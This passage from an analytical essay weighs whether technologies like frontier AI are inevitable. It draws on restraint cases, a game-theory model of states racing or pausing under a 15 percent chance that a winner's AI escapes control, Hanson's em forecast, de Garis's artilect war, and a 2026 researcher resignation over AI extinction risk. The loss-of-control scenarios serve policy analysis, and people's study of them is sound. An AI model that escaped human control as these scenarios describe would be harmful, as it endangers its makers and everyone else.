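Grace points out that people don't build most of the machines they could, because most would be useless, and no treaty is needed to stop them. She argues that an AI likely to destroy the world, including its makers, belongs in the same category. Companies might still build one by mistake, or because they disagree about the danger, but no deep economic force would make them want one.

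She also lists technologies, including fracking, gene drives, geoengineering and human cloning, that she thinks have real economic value but that people have slowed down over safety or ethical concerns. From the 1970s to the 2000s, US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Many countries have refused to allow genetic changes to human embryos, though they have no explicit agreement to do so. Scientists have sometimes restrained themselves too. Early recombinant DNA researchers, for example, paused some of their experiments.

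Maas's *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) describes strategically promising technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, though many had thought them inevitable. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases, many of which he says need much more investigation. He also argues that we probably underestimate how often restraint happens. A cancelled project leaves no product to study, and historians may give the wrong reason for its absence. If officials quietly turn down a weapon early on, hardly anyone may learn that it was an option.

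Some of these cases may not involve restraint, since a company that drops a product because it doesn't sell gives up nothing valuable. Grace and Maas have the same problem as Ogburn and Thomas, because a list of successes leaves out failures. To learn how often restraint works, we would need to count all the serious attempts to stop a technology, including those that failed.

Barnett and colleagues describe some failed attempts to control a technology. Catholic monarchs could not control the printing press well enough to stop the growth of Protestantism. Smugglers took the designs of British industrial machines abroad despite an export ban. In the 1990s the US government tried to restrict strong encryption and gave up within five years. In each case the authorities were trying to stop people from copying something that already existed and was easy to copy. These cases are a poor comparison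 for stopping a new AI model that needs a huge data centre to train, but a good one for controlling a model once anyone can download it.

They also propose a test to explain which attempts succeed. They think people can restrain a technology that has a good substitute, such as nuclear power, which coal and gas can replace, but not one that offers a quick and overwhelming advantage, such as nuclear weapons. They do not see human cloning as a counterexample, because it would take decades or centuries to give a country an advantage.

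Drago calls the claim unfalsifiable because its defenders can always say that a technology nobody developed was not decisive. Answering him requires naming the decisive technologies in advance and then seeing whether any are stopped. Biological weapons would be a fair test. The United States renounced them in 1969, which is evidence that a great power can give up a weapon while it has a dangerous rival. A treaty banned them in 1972, but the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran an enormous programme, so a ban without inspections may not hold.

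### Supersonic airliners and nuclear power

In 1962 Britain and France agreed to build the supersonic airliner Concorde. The following year President Kennedy committed the United States to building its own, partly because he feared losing the market. The Soviet Union was working on one too. Dropping out must have seemed too risky for any of them.

A supersonic aircraft makes a loud boom along its whole path. In 1964 the US government flew jets over Oklahoma City for six months to test how people would react, and about a quarter of the residents said they could not learn to live with the noise. The physicist William Shurcliff started a campaign against the aircraft in 1967. Many economists doubted that it would make money, and in 1971 Congress stopped the funding.

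By the time Concorde entered service in 1976, US regulators had banned civil supersonic flights over land and the price of oil had risen steeply. Only British Airways and Air France bought it. They retired it in 2003, three years after a crash near Paris killed 113 people, and no airline has flown passengers faster than sound since. Congress stopped the US programme to build a supersonic airliner 55 years ago, and the country has lost very little as a result. Supersonic passenger flights may yet return, as President Trump ordered regulators in 2025 to lift the ban on flights over land.

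Nuclear power had a larger market. American utilities ordered many reactors in the late 1960s and early 1970s. Then demand for electricity grew more slowly than they expected, interest rates rose, and new safety rules and lawsuits made construction slower and more expensive. Orders fell sharply after 1974. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, in which part of a reactor core melted, increased public opposition, but the slump had already begun. Utilities cancelled more than a hundred reactors and, after 1978, ordered no new ones for about thirty years.

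But they kept most of their existing reactors running, and these still produce nearly a fifth of the country's electricity. France, which had little coal or oil of its own, built dozens of reactors after the 1973 oil crisis and now gets about two thirds of its electricity from them. This supports the substitutes test, since the country that stopped building had plenty of other fuels.

In both cases the military version continued, as Dafoe's mechanism would lead us to expect. Air forces kept flying supersonic jets, and the US Navy kept building nuclear submarines.

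| | Supersonic airliners | Nuclear power in the United States | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | Poor for most airlines | Uncertain, and worse as costs rose | Potentially very large in almost every industry |
| Military value | Little for airliners | Little for power stations | High if its owner can control it |
| Substitute | Ordinary jets | Coal, gas and later renewables | Less capable AI for many uses |
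| What slowed it | Cost, noise and protest | Cost, weak demand, regulation and protest | No lasting halt so far |
| How long | 55 years in the United States | About 30 years without new orders | Not applicable |

Frontier AI is not much like either of these in profit or military value, so their history should not make anyone confident that protest and rising costs will stop it. Nuclear weapons are a closer match. Countries have limited their spread, but South Africa is the only country that has built its own and then given them up.

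The comparison also depends on which kind of AI we mean. Countries that gave up superintelligence could still use weaker AI to develop medicines or write software. An AI that nobody can control makes a poor weapon, because it endangers its owner as well as the enemy.

### Whether a safer version could win

Barnett and colleagues think that the form AI takes is also fixed. A cleaner with a better vacuum can still clean only one room at a time, while a company with a thousand robots can clean a thousand at once. They infer that AI that replaces workers will outcompete AI that assists them, regardless of what people prefer.

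Drago hopes to change this by developing better tools for workers early enough. His model is renewable energy, which governments subsidised for years before it could compete with fossil fuels. He expects a large market for tools that help people keep their jobs, though perhaps only while they still have wages to spend. His company has an interest in this conclusion, just as Mechanize has an interest in recruiting engineers who believe full automation is inevitable.

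Dafoe considers this kind of steering important and difficult. Somebody has to find two technologies that are both nearly within reach, predict the effects of each, and persuade funders to back the better one. It is much easier to add a safety device to something people already want. In principle, he says, somebody could have invented the seat belt before the car. Renewable energy is good evidence that a substitute can succeed, but doing so took decades and a lot of public money.

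### When stopping serves a state's own interest

The usual objection to a ban on superintelligence is that each country would do better by racing, whatever its rivals did. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) tests this claim using game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for such a ban.

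The model has two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, and each must either race or pause. A state that races works faster, but if it wins, there is a 15 percent chance that its AI will escape control. A state that pauses takes no such risk. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − W to the loser, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. Both states lose C in a catastrophe.

Suppose that the two states are equally capable and that the loser gets nothing, so W is 1. If both make the same choice, each has a 50 percent chance of winning. If only one races, its chance of winning rises to about 82 percent in the version of the model where the more capable side usually wins. A state that races while its rival pauses therefore expects

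0.82 × (0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × C)

If C is 1, this comes to 0.57, which is more than the 0.50 it would get by also pausing. If C is 2, this comes to only 0.45. The other numbers in the table come from the same formulas.

| One state's expected payoff | C = 1 | C = 2 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races and the rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.45 | −0.53 |
| It pauses and the rival races | 0.06 | −0.06 | −1.04 |
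| Both race | 0.28 | 0.13 | −1.08 |
| Stable result | Both race | Both pause or both race | Both pause |

When C is 1, both states race, although both would be better off if both paused. When C is 2, each state wants to do whatever the other does, so the result depends on trust. When C is 10, each state does better by pausing, even if the other races.

More generally, a state should join a pause that its rival is keeping if

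C ≥ [W / (1 − s)] × (1 − e^−B) × q − 1

Here s is the chance that a racing winner avoids catastrophe, which is 0.85, B measures how much racing improves a state's chance of winning, and q is the state's own chance of losing if both make the same choice. For two equal states, the threshold is a catastrophe about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Each state would pause while its rival races only if C were at least 8.9.

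The threshold is higher for a state that is behind, because it has less to lose by racing. Suppose the frontrunner has an 88 percent chance of winning if both make the same choice. If C is 2, the frontrunner should pause whatever the laggard does, but the laggard should race. The laggard should join the pause only if C is at least about 3.6.

Roussel and colleagues also find that a pause is easier to sustain if winning brings a smaller advantage or the states are less sure who would win. They believe governments increasingly see loss of control as a serious danger, citing open letters, opinion polls and new AI safety institutes. But an opinion poll is only indirect evidence of what a president or a general believes about C.

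The word "pause" is also misleading. In the model, one state still wins when both pause, and it always wins safely. So the formulas describe careful development that eventually succeeds, which is much more attractive than giving up superintelligence altogether. If nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe, a real moratorium might give neither state the reward for a safe win. The model also has only two players, who choose once and cannot cheat after promising to pause.

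Still, the paper is a good answer to the claim that racing is always in a state's interest. Grace made a similar point in 2022 with a simpler game. In one of her examples, the rival is already racing, but putting everything into safety is still the best choice because half of that work also helps make the rival's AI safe. Calling the situation a race doesn't settle whether a country should race, because that depends on numbers that people disagree about.

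### What a delay is worth

Barnett and colleagues compare humanity to a stream running down to a valley and say that barriers only delay its arrival. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply by someone who also accepts technological determinism, points out that plenty of water is still in lakes and glaciers, and some ice has stayed frozen for more than a million years. How an inevitable outcome comes about also matters. Britain would have lost its empire sooner or later, but Canada became independent slowly and peacefully, while independence in India displaced millions and killed hundreds of thousands.

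Suppose everyone agrees that superintelligence will come eventually. If researchers have a 5 percent chance each year of finding a reliable way to control it, a five-year delay gives them about a 23 percent chance of finding one in that time. Grace adds that public opinion and relations between countries can change a lot in a few years, so a short delay may make a longer one possible.

Delay also has drawbacks. People will die of diseases that advanced AI might have cured, and *Water Above the Ocean* gives self-driving cars as a case where obstruction could lead to many deaths. Grace also considers that safety research may work best on AI that is nearly dangerous, in which case it would be better to delay later. If computer chips keep improving during a pause, AI progress might also be faster and harder to control when the pause ends. A delay is most useful if people spend it on work they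 could not otherwise finish.

### A checklist for judging inevitability

Anyone who hears that a technology is inevitable should first ask which of the four claims the speaker means, and over what period. These observations should then make the claim more or less believable:

| What to look at | More reason to believe it | Less reason to believe it |
|---|---|---|
| Who would suffer | Other people bear most of the harm | The builders expect to be among the victims |
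| Substitutes | Nothing else does the job | A safer technology does most of it |
| Rivals | A country that abstains quickly loses wealth or security | Countries that abstained lost little |
| Who can build it | Many groups can, with ordinary equipment | A few can, with equipment that inspectors can find |
| The winner's lead | The first to build it can dominate the rest | The benefits spread and others can catch up |
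| Past attempts | Restraint failed with technologies of similar value | Countries gave up similar technologies for decades |
| Agreements | Cheats can hide their work | Others would notice cheating in time to respond |
| Efforts to slow it | Work moves elsewhere at the same speed | Work slows down everywhere |

None of these observations settles whether a delay is worthwhile. That depends on whether people are using the extra time to make the technology safer, and on what others lose while they wait.

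## The case for describing a bad future before trying to prevent it

Robin Hanson thinks that before people try to delay or redirect a dangerous technology, it is worth working out in detail what would happen if nobody did. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he forecasts a world run by copies of human minds and says very little about how anyone might prevent it.

An em, short for emulation, is a computer model of a particular person's brain. Engineers would scan the brain to record its cells and connections, then run a model that processes signals the same way. Hanson, interviewed by Fitch in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, compares this to running old software on a new computer. A programmer can write an emulator that makes the new machine behave like the old one without understanding the software. If the engineers succeeded, the em would argue, work and fall in love much as the original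 person did. Hanson expects ems within about a century, and expects their era to last only a year or two before something even stranger replaces it.

### A forecast of what happens if nobody pushes

Hanson works out what he expects before he considers what he hopes or fears. In a passage reprinted on Econlib, he writes that he looks first for what is likely to happen "if no special effort is made to avoid it", so his book is a baseline forecast. He argues that people can't say much about which way to push the future unless they know where it would go without a push. Similarly, a doctor who doesn't know how an illness develops untreated can't tell whether a drug works.

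Robin Hanson presents his description of the future as a first step. The Future of Life Institute's *Robin Hanson on The Age of Em* (2016) quotes him as writing that a "no-action baseline" can help people analyse how to change the outcome, and that his book only begins that analysis.

Hanson also says that his book breaks a taboo. He thinks that once people see something as a problem for society to solve, they are allowed to discuss failure only to scare others into trying harder. For example, residents campaigning against a new airport might resent a neighbour who studies how to live with the noise, because the study seems like giving up. A strong taboo would leave people knowing least about the situation they will face if prevention fails. Hanson probably overstates the taboo, since insurers and civil defence planners routinely study disasters without being accused of wanting them.

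Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, quotes Hanson's estimate that his analysis will usefully inform at least 30 percent of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and at least 10 percent overall. Hanson puts the chance that the whole forecast is right at less than one in a thousand. He told Fitch that he therefore avoids making one detail depend on several others, so that readers can reject many of the details and keep the rest.

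A key assumption of Hanson's is that ems will arrive before any other human-level AI. Alexander points out that Hanson set aside surveys of AI researchers, who mostly expected human-level AI within fifty years, and relied on informal conversations that suggested it would take centuries. AI has since advanced enormously without copying anyone's brain, and nobody has emulated a human brain, so Hanson was probably wrong about the order. But some of his reasoning applies to any worker that a company can copy.

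### How copying leads to very low wages

The book's central argument is about pay. Suppose it costs $1 an hour to rent the hardware for one em, and programmers earn $60 an hour.

1. A company scans an excellent programmer who is willing to let it copy her.
2. Each copy costs $1 an hour to run and can earn $60, so it pays to make more. An employer with a thousand vacancies can fill them all with copies of the same person.
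3. The copies compete for work. A copy without a job would rather accept $50 than nothing, and another would rather accept $40.
4. Wages stop falling at about $1, because a copy that earns less can't pay for its own hardware.
5. Human programmers now have to compete with workers who charge $1 an hour, which is too little for a human to live on.

Hanson also concludes that talent would no longer earn much extra, since a company could copy a brilliant lawyer as easily as a janitor. Employers would therefore hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than they do now. He assumes that the economy will double every month. At that rate it would reach 4,096 times its original size after a year, and humans who owned a share of it could become extremely rich. *The Social Science of Computerized Brains* (Baum, 2017) quotes his view that humans who owned nothing would be "likely to starve".

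Nobody in this argument tries to prevent the outcome, but it shows where somebody could. A government could limit copying or set a minimum wage for ems. The ems could form a union, since Hanson explicitly assumes they "have not organized to avoid competing with each other". The most useful finding is that a human's survival would depend on owning something, so a government that believed the forecast could give every citizen a share of the economy before wages collapsed.

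The book also makes some opportunities harder to see. Hanson told Fitch that he describes the settled em era, not the transition to it, because a settled economy is easier to analyse. He also assumes light regulation. These simplifications are normal for an economist, but humans would have the most influence during the transition, while ems were few and humans still made the laws. In *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, on Bet On It, Hanson's colleague Bryan Caplan estimates that only about 2 percent of the book is about the lives of biological humans.

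Fitch suggested that since ems would agree to contracts before being created, those contracts might protect humans, for example by requiring all ems to leave Earth after eighteen months. Hanson answered, "Yeah, that's just not going to work." He then compared worried humans to farmers before the industrial revolution, who could have sent their children to the city to become successful industrialists. The comparison is a reason to welcome the change, but it doesn't explain why the contract would fail.

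### Predicting a war while building the machines

Hugo de Garis predicted a much worse future and worked on the technology he thought would cause it. In *The Artilect War*, he predicts that people will split into camps this century over whether to build "artilects", machines with godlike intelligence. He calls those in favour Cosmists. Their opponents, the Terrans, fear that artilects would exterminate humanity, and a third group, the Cyborgs, want to become artilects by adding machinery to their own brains. De Garis thinks the Terrans will have to attack before the machines are too powerful to defeat. He expects the Cosmists to foresee this and arm themselves, and the war to kill billions.

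He gets the figure of billions by extending a line through the Napoleonic Wars, which he says killed 1 million people, the First World War, with 20 million deaths, and the Second, with 50 to 100 million. Three wars are very weak evidence of a trend. The line also leaves out the Taiping Rebellion, which killed at least 20 million people in China in the mid-nineteenth century. No war since 1945 has come close to the line.

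When he wrote this in 2008, de Garis was directing the China-Brain Project at Xiamen University, a four-year attempt to build an artificial brain out of 15,000 small neural networks. He wrote that technologists were creating the problem and gave his own project as an example. He said he was highly ambivalent and asked philosophers to study the question, but he proposed no way to prevent the war. In 2026 he was still debating whether the war was inevitable.

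Hanson also leaves prevention to others, but he is not building ems, so at worst his approach means missing remedies he might have thought of. If de Garis was right, his work brought the war closer, but only slightly, since his budget was 3 million yuan.

One Cosmist argument de Garis lists is that building artilects is "inevitable, because we will choose to do it", but people can choose differently. At the end of his talks, he asked audiences to vote on whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk of extermination, and they usually split between 60/40 and 40/60. He took this as a sign that the conflict over artilects would be bitter. It is also evidence against an irresistible human urge to build them, although a determined minority might be enough to do so.

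Readers of an interview with de Garis debated his prediction of an artilect war on an online forum. One reader, who did not think superhuman AI was inevitable, asked whether people who worried about AI saw any way to avoid the war. Another replied that the burden of proof belonged to de Garis, whose prediction sounded "more like storytelling than inferential forecasting". The first reader largely agreed, denied trying to put the burden on anyone, and offered a more specific path to war by asking what an Israeli prime minister would do on learning that an Iranian AI would probably start improving itself explosively within two months. A third reader called the predicted war silly, arguing that opponents of technology have never had much power, and expected campaigns to tax the technological rich instead.

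The second reader was right that de Garis first had to give good reasons to expect a war. To show that it was inevitable, he would also have had to show that every plausible way of avoiding it would fail. The Iranian example is a better start than his own story because it identifies a decision and the person who would make it. Readers can then ask whether something would change that decision, such as inspections that both governments trusted.

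### Whether the baseline leaves out politics

Caplan thinks the book's craziest claim is that the economy could double every month or even faster. On Econlib, he argues that hundreds of bottlenecks would slow this growth, including shortages of key natural resources. Some of these bottlenecks are political, and he thinks something as simple as zoning could be enough. Even the most permissive governments regulate a great deal, especially when a technology threatens people in power.

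In a reply that Caplan reprints on Econlib (2016), Hanson says that regulation will delay the em era and that his book is mainly about what happens once people have overcome such obstacles. He asks whether Caplan thinks the obstacles would last forever, even if removing them might let one city or nation dominate the world. Caplan answers that faster growth runs into more obstacles, so an economy that doubled every month would have to overcome them faster and faster.

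They could settle part of this by agreeing on what counts as a "special effort". Governments already enforce zoning and labour laws, so a baseline forecast should include those laws and leave out only new measures aimed at the harm. Hanson assumes less regulation than governments normally impose, so his forecast is partly a prediction that competition will force them to regulate less. That may be correct, but it is a claim about politics and needs its own evidence.

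In Washington Monthly, the political scientist Henry Farrell doubts that anyone could make such a specific forecast. Hanson assumes that competition quickly leads societies to efficient arrangements, but Farrell thinks politics and imitation explain why companies come to resemble one another at least as well as competition does. As an alternative, he recommends the novels of Hannu Rajaniemi, in which people use the same technology to build vast hierarchies that exploit emulated minds. Farrell thinks social science can identify the forces that limit the range of possible futures but can't determine which future will occur.

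Leaving out politics can also make a forecast too optimistic. Musgrave argues in *Robin Hanson, The Age of Em* that Hanson's book is too optimistic because it neglects the failures of cooperation that lead to war and predation. The book's longest description of war among ems is two and a half pages long.

These are good reasons to doubt that the em world would turn out as Hanson describes, but weaker reasons to think he should not have described it. Baum criticises much of the book but still values it as a baseline that other researchers can vary. For example, someone who thinks zoning would slow the ems can add it to the forecast and work out what changes.

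### Whether calm description amounts to approval

Hanson told Caplan, "It isn't my job to make readers like the age of em". But Caplan accuses him of presenting the em era favourably and then, when challenged, claiming that he was only describing it. For example, Hanson reminds readers alarmed by subsistence wages that nearly all animals and most humans in history have lived at subsistence level. Caplan replies that this would hardly comfort a parent whose child was going to earn such a wage.

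Caplan has a point. Hanson also told Fitch that he was not trying to make anyone like or dislike the em world, but by the end of the interview he hoped to persuade readers that it was "not as bad as you thought maybe". Baum quotes a proposal in the book to subsidise related technologies so that the em era arrives sooner. In *Baum on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replies that he tried not to take much of a position and that readers always look for one, but he doesn't explain the subsidy.

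But a reader can accept Hanson's description without sharing his approval. Alexander thought parts of the book were closer to a manifesto than a forecast, such as the pages promoting one of Hanson's favourite causes, prediction markets, where people bet on future events. He accepted most of the description but was appalled by where it could lead. He argued that if employers can adjust an em's mind, they may end up with workers who think only about the task in front of them. Hanson replied in Overcoming Bias' *Alexander on Age of Em* that wandering minds and office friendships help people work well. He also said he was more expert on what would happen than on how valuable the result would be, which seems a sensible reason to let other people judge its value.

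Caplan used the description in a similar way to test one of Hanson's reassurances. Hanson hopes that ems will leave humans their property, much as workers today leave retirees theirs, because both groups rely on the same laws. But ems think so fast that about a hundred of their generations could pass in one human year. If each generation had a 0.5 percent chance of seizing human property, the chance of a seizure within the year would be

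1 − 0.995^100 ≈ 0.39

Caplan chose the 0.5 percent figure as an illustration, and he expects ems to be too docile to rebel. But the calculation shows that even a very small risk in each generation would make Hanson's hope fragile.

### How far ahead to look

Some critics think describing distant futures distracts from what is happening now. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann, in *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*, gives the example of fracking, the extraction of oil and gas by fracturing rock. The idea was not new, but he says it surprised policymakers because they expected the latest scientific breakthroughs to decide where energy would come from.

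Nordmann distinguishes the future of the world we know from a future transformed by new technology. Rising sea levels belong to the first kind, because we can project them from existing trends. A machine that reads minds belongs to the second, because it depends on breakthroughs nobody has made. He thinks it makes no sense to try to anticipate the second kind. The people living there would have grown used to the technology and changed their values, so it would be paternalistic to judge it for them by ours. Hanson makes a similar point when he advises readers who are tempted to fight the em future to first look at it from its residents' point of view. Unlike Nordmann, who wants us to stop trying to foresee such a future, Hanson concludes that we should describe it more carefully.

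Nordmann would still let people imagine such worlds, provided that they treat them as proposals. He argues that if we call the em world a possible future, we can only expect it, prepare for it or perhaps try to prevent it, whereas calling it a proposal lets us ask whether we want it. This advice works well for a company's advertised vision of the future, but less well for harms that nobody proposes. No one in Hanson's argument wants humans to starve, and readers have to follow the effects of competition to discover that humans might. Policymakers may have missed fracking because they were looking at the wrong technologies rather than too far ahead.

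Seth Lazar, a philosopher who works on the ethics of AI, offered a compromise in 2025. He agrees that nobody can reliably predict how a whole society will turn out. But he thinks researchers need to look ahead when a technology is advancing quickly, could spread soon after a discovery, might have very good or very bad effects, and can still be influenced. They should look as far as what he calls the technological horizon, which includes the worlds we can reasonably understand from today's technology and institutions, and identify features within it that make harm more likely. For example, a few large companies already control the platforms where AI agents will work, so he expects agents to concentrate power further unless someone acts.

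Lazar also denies that attention to future harms must reduce attention to present ones. Whether it does is an empirical question, and attention to one problem may draw attention to another. He gives the example of machine learning systems that make decisions about people. Researchers warned early that these systems could discriminate against minorities and proposed ways to prevent it, and Lazar thinks this is why the harm has been smaller than many feared. He doesn't measure how much the warnings contributed, but describing the harm plausibly helped people prevent it.

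He suspects that even AI that could transform every part of society is within the horizon, since the same companies will probably build it from systems like today's. Ems are probably beyond that horizon. But Hanson's argument about wages depends only on workers being cheap to copy, and AI agents already are, so that part of his forecast deserves attention now.

### Signs that a description has become fatalistic

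A forecaster who describes what will happen if nobody acts can come to believe that action is impossible. The following signs suggest, but don't prove, that this has happened. Hanson shows two of them in his interview with Fitch, although in his book he invites readers to use his baseline forecast to look for policies.

- The forecaster drops the condition, so that "there will be a war if nobody prevents it" becomes "there will be a war". De Garis writes in different parts of the same paper that the war will kill billions, that it is likely, and that it may happen.
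- People's choices can cause the harm but apparently can't prevent it, as in the claim that artilects are inevitable because we will choose to build them.
- The forecaster rejects a remedy without giving a reason, as Hanson did with Fitch's contract.
- All the advice is about adapting. Hanson said that he would want his children to try to become ems. Such advice can be useful, but only to someone who has also looked at the alternatives.
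- The forecaster can't name anything that would make the harm less likely. An engineer who expects a dam to fail should be able to say which repairs might save it, or which ones she has considered and why they wouldn't work.

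## Whether someone who predicts harm owes a proposal

Jacob Coxon, 27, announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 in seven posts on the social network X. He had worked for three years, mostly at Anthropic's rival OpenAI, on pretraining, the stage in which an AI model learns from enormous amounts of text. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He said the people building AI earnestly believe that it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

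According to Nolan, Coxon thought that OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but raced anyway because they trusted no rival to be as careful. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), and Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development. Within a week, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had just published a plan to slow down without halting training, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

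A common complaint was that Coxon had proposed no remedy. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) writes that a friend, an arts reporter, asked her what to do about the impending apocalypse, and that she could find no answer in Coxon's posts. He had not named a project to shut down, a law to pass or an executive who should resign, and he had shared no emails or screenshots. Forlini also quotes the journalist Taylor Lorenz, who expected such general fears to produce "terrible policy", and Ian Krietzberg of Puck News, who said Coxon was not a whistleblower because he revealed nothing secret.

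Coxon asked his fellow researchers whether they wanted to start training a superintelligent system "without a rigorous understanding of its mind", and whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or call for different conditions. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) also quotes his sixth post, which said that a fix might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". So he mentioned a remedy, but he didn't say who would impose the ban or how long it would last.

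Forlini did not think Coxon had done more harm than good. She admired him for giving up his Anthropic stock. He left two months before any of it vested, according to *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026). She also thought his vagueness might make it easier for others to speak up, since they would not feel they had to prove everything first.

### Four things a predictor might owe

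Forlini complains of both a lack of evidence and a lack of remedies. Someone in Coxon's position might have a duty to warn other people, give them the evidence, propose a remedy, and stop taking part in the work, and they can do some of these without the others. In 1978 the structural engineer William LeMessurier calculated that a strong storm could bring down the Citicorp tower in New York, which he had helped design. He told the owners and proposed welding steel plates over the weak joints, and welders did the work at night. But he did not warn the tower's neighbours, and the public learned of the danger only in 1995.

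The duty to warn is the easiest to establish, because a warning is often the least demanding kind of rescue, and it is strongest for people who know something that others don't. The philosopher Peter Singer argued in 1972 that if you pass a child drowning in a shallow pond, you should wade in and save the child, even though you will ruin your clothes. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon defended a more modest principle, that you should prevent something very bad if you can do so with only a slight or moderate sacrifice. He also thought it wrong to withhold, out of mere indifference, information that would greatly help somebody.

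American law imposes no general duty to help strangers, but some special relationships create one. In 1969 a patient told a psychologist at the University of California that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned the man and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and he killed her. In 1976 the California Supreme Court ruled that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a person whom their patient threatens, which may mean warning that person even if the therapist has no cure for the patient.

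The Tarasoff case involved a known victim and a specific threat. A prediction that AI may kill everyone within a decade is much less certain, and a false alarm can also hurt people. The code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery tells computing professionals to report signs of risk, but also notes that misguided reports can do harm. Giving a warning can also harm the person who gives it. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) describes long social media threads "exposing" former employees who speak out, and finds that industry insiders and political groups have been promoting these threads. The risk of such attacks could excuse a junior employee from going public, but it would hardly excuse them from telling a manager.

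**Evidence.** Richard De George set out conditions for whistleblowing in a 1981 article on the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could catch fire in rear-end collisions. He argued that an engineer may go public if the product threatens serious harm and her superiors have ignored her. In his view, she is obliged to do so only if she also has evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer and good reason to think that publicity will work. By this standard Coxon was probably free to keep quiet, because he published no such evidence. Heather Douglas, a philosopher of science, argues that scientists have the same duty as everyone else not to be reckless or negligent, including about the harm they might do by being wrong. A researcher who predicts a catastrophe should therefore say what she has observed, what she has inferred and what would show that she was mistaken.

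Coxon's claim about what AI developers believe was easy to check, because the developers could answer. Hubinger confirmed it, as did Samuel Marks, who leads another team at Anthropic. Marks added that the most senior employees were the most worried. Their agreement is evidence that the staff are afraid, but not that their fear is justified. Coxon offered much less support for his charge that the companies were cutting corners. Antonin (2026), in *Good people refuse to do bad things*, compares him to the Facebook employee who faced a similar choice five years earlier. But she had the company's own research on how Instagram affected teenage girls, which outsiders could read and judge.

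Confidentiality agreements and security concerns limit what an employee can publish. A detailed account of how a model broke into a computer system, for example, could help somebody repeat the attack. An employee can often give such evidence to a regulator or an independent evaluator instead. Joe Benton shares most of Coxon's fears. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he explains why he left two weeks earlier to join METR, an independent evaluator that tests how safe AI companies' systems are.

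Kant called helping others an imperfect duty, meaning that everyone must do some of it but may choose how and how much. Working out a remedy fits this description better than giving a warning does, because it can take years, it may need skills that the person who predicts the harm lacks, and there is no clear point at which she has done enough. Someone who sees smoke coming from a house should call the fire brigade, but she doesn't have to tell them how to fight the fire.

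The duty is stricter for someone who helped cause the danger, particularly if she understands it better than anyone else. LeMessurier met both conditions, since he had worked on the tower and knew which joints were weak. A professional role can also make the duty stricter. A doctor who tells a patient about a tumour must also discuss treatment or refer the patient to somebody who can. Someone who predicts harm but has no remedy can often direct people to somebody who can discuss one.

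**Stopping.** Most philosophers think that the duty not to harm people is stricter than the duty to help them. Michael Davis used a similar thought in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996) to explain why insiders must speak. He pointed out that typical whistleblowers belong to the organisation that is doing wrong, so their own work will contribute to the wrong if they say nothing. Some people in this position conclude that they should also leave, as the physicist Joseph Rotblat left the atomic bomb project. An employee with a family to support or a visa that depends on her job has more to lose, so she may have reason to move to other work inside the company before she resigns.

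### Why a warning may come without a remedy

On 5 June 1981 the US Centers for Disease Control published a short report on five young men in Los Angeles with a rare pneumonia, the first published cases of AIDS. The doctors who reported the cases did not know what was making the men ill or how to treat them. Doctors elsewhere recognised the pattern in their own patients, and in March 1983 officials published advice on avoiding infection, before scientists agreed on which virus was responsible. If the CDC had insisted on a remedy before publishing, it would have delayed the report and everything that followed from it.

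A rule against warning without a remedy would do the most damage where the danger is greatest, because nobody has a solution yet to the hardest problems. It would also silence people who are good at identifying problems but not at solving them. The doctors who noticed the five cases were immunologists and epidemiologists. Chemists and virologists needed another fifteen years to develop the drugs, and persuading people to change their behaviour took other skills.

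People often answer a warning by asking, "So what do you suggest?" The question is reasonable, but having no answer is no reason to doubt the warning. The five men were ill whether or not anyone could treat them. Even so, someone who gives a true warning without proposing a remedy may not have done enough.

A different argument is that early proposals stop people from thinking. The psychologist Norman Maier noticed that groups start suggesting solutions almost as soon as they hear about a problem. Members then defend their own suggestions and never reach better ones. His rule was that a group should discuss the problem as thoroughly as possible before anyone proposes a solution.

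Robyn Dawes describes one of Maier's tests of this rule in *Rational Choice in an Uncertain World* (1988):

1. Volunteers play three workers on an assembly line, who take turns at three jobs of differing difficulty, and their foreman. The ablest worker insists on rotating because he gets bored. The least able is slow at the harder jobs.
2. An efficiency expert recommends that they stop rotating and that each worker keep the job that suits his ability. Output would rise by 20 percent.
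3. Some groups get Maier's rule before they discuss this advice, and others don't.
4. Groups without the rule start arguing at once about whether productivity matters more than boredom.
5. Groups with the rule are much more likely to find a compromise, in which the two abler workers swap jobs and the third stays on the easiest one. Output rises by 19 percent, and the ablest worker still gets some variety.

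The exercise has a neat answer that satisfies nearly everyone, while the dangers of a new technology may have no such answer. The exercise also took place in a single meeting, where waiting did no harm, and the groups that did well had already heard a proposal from the efficiency expert before they began. The experiment therefore gives little reason to keep a remedy secret, but it does give a reason to describe the danger first and let people question the description before they argue about the remedy.

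In a 1960 experiment, Maier and L. Richard Hoffman asked groups that had already solved a problem to solve it again. The second solutions tended to be better than the first. Someone who predicts harm could apply this by publishing an early proposal, labelling it as a first attempt and asking for others. This approach would suit a danger that may arrive before people finish discussing it.

### Why a warning may not be enough

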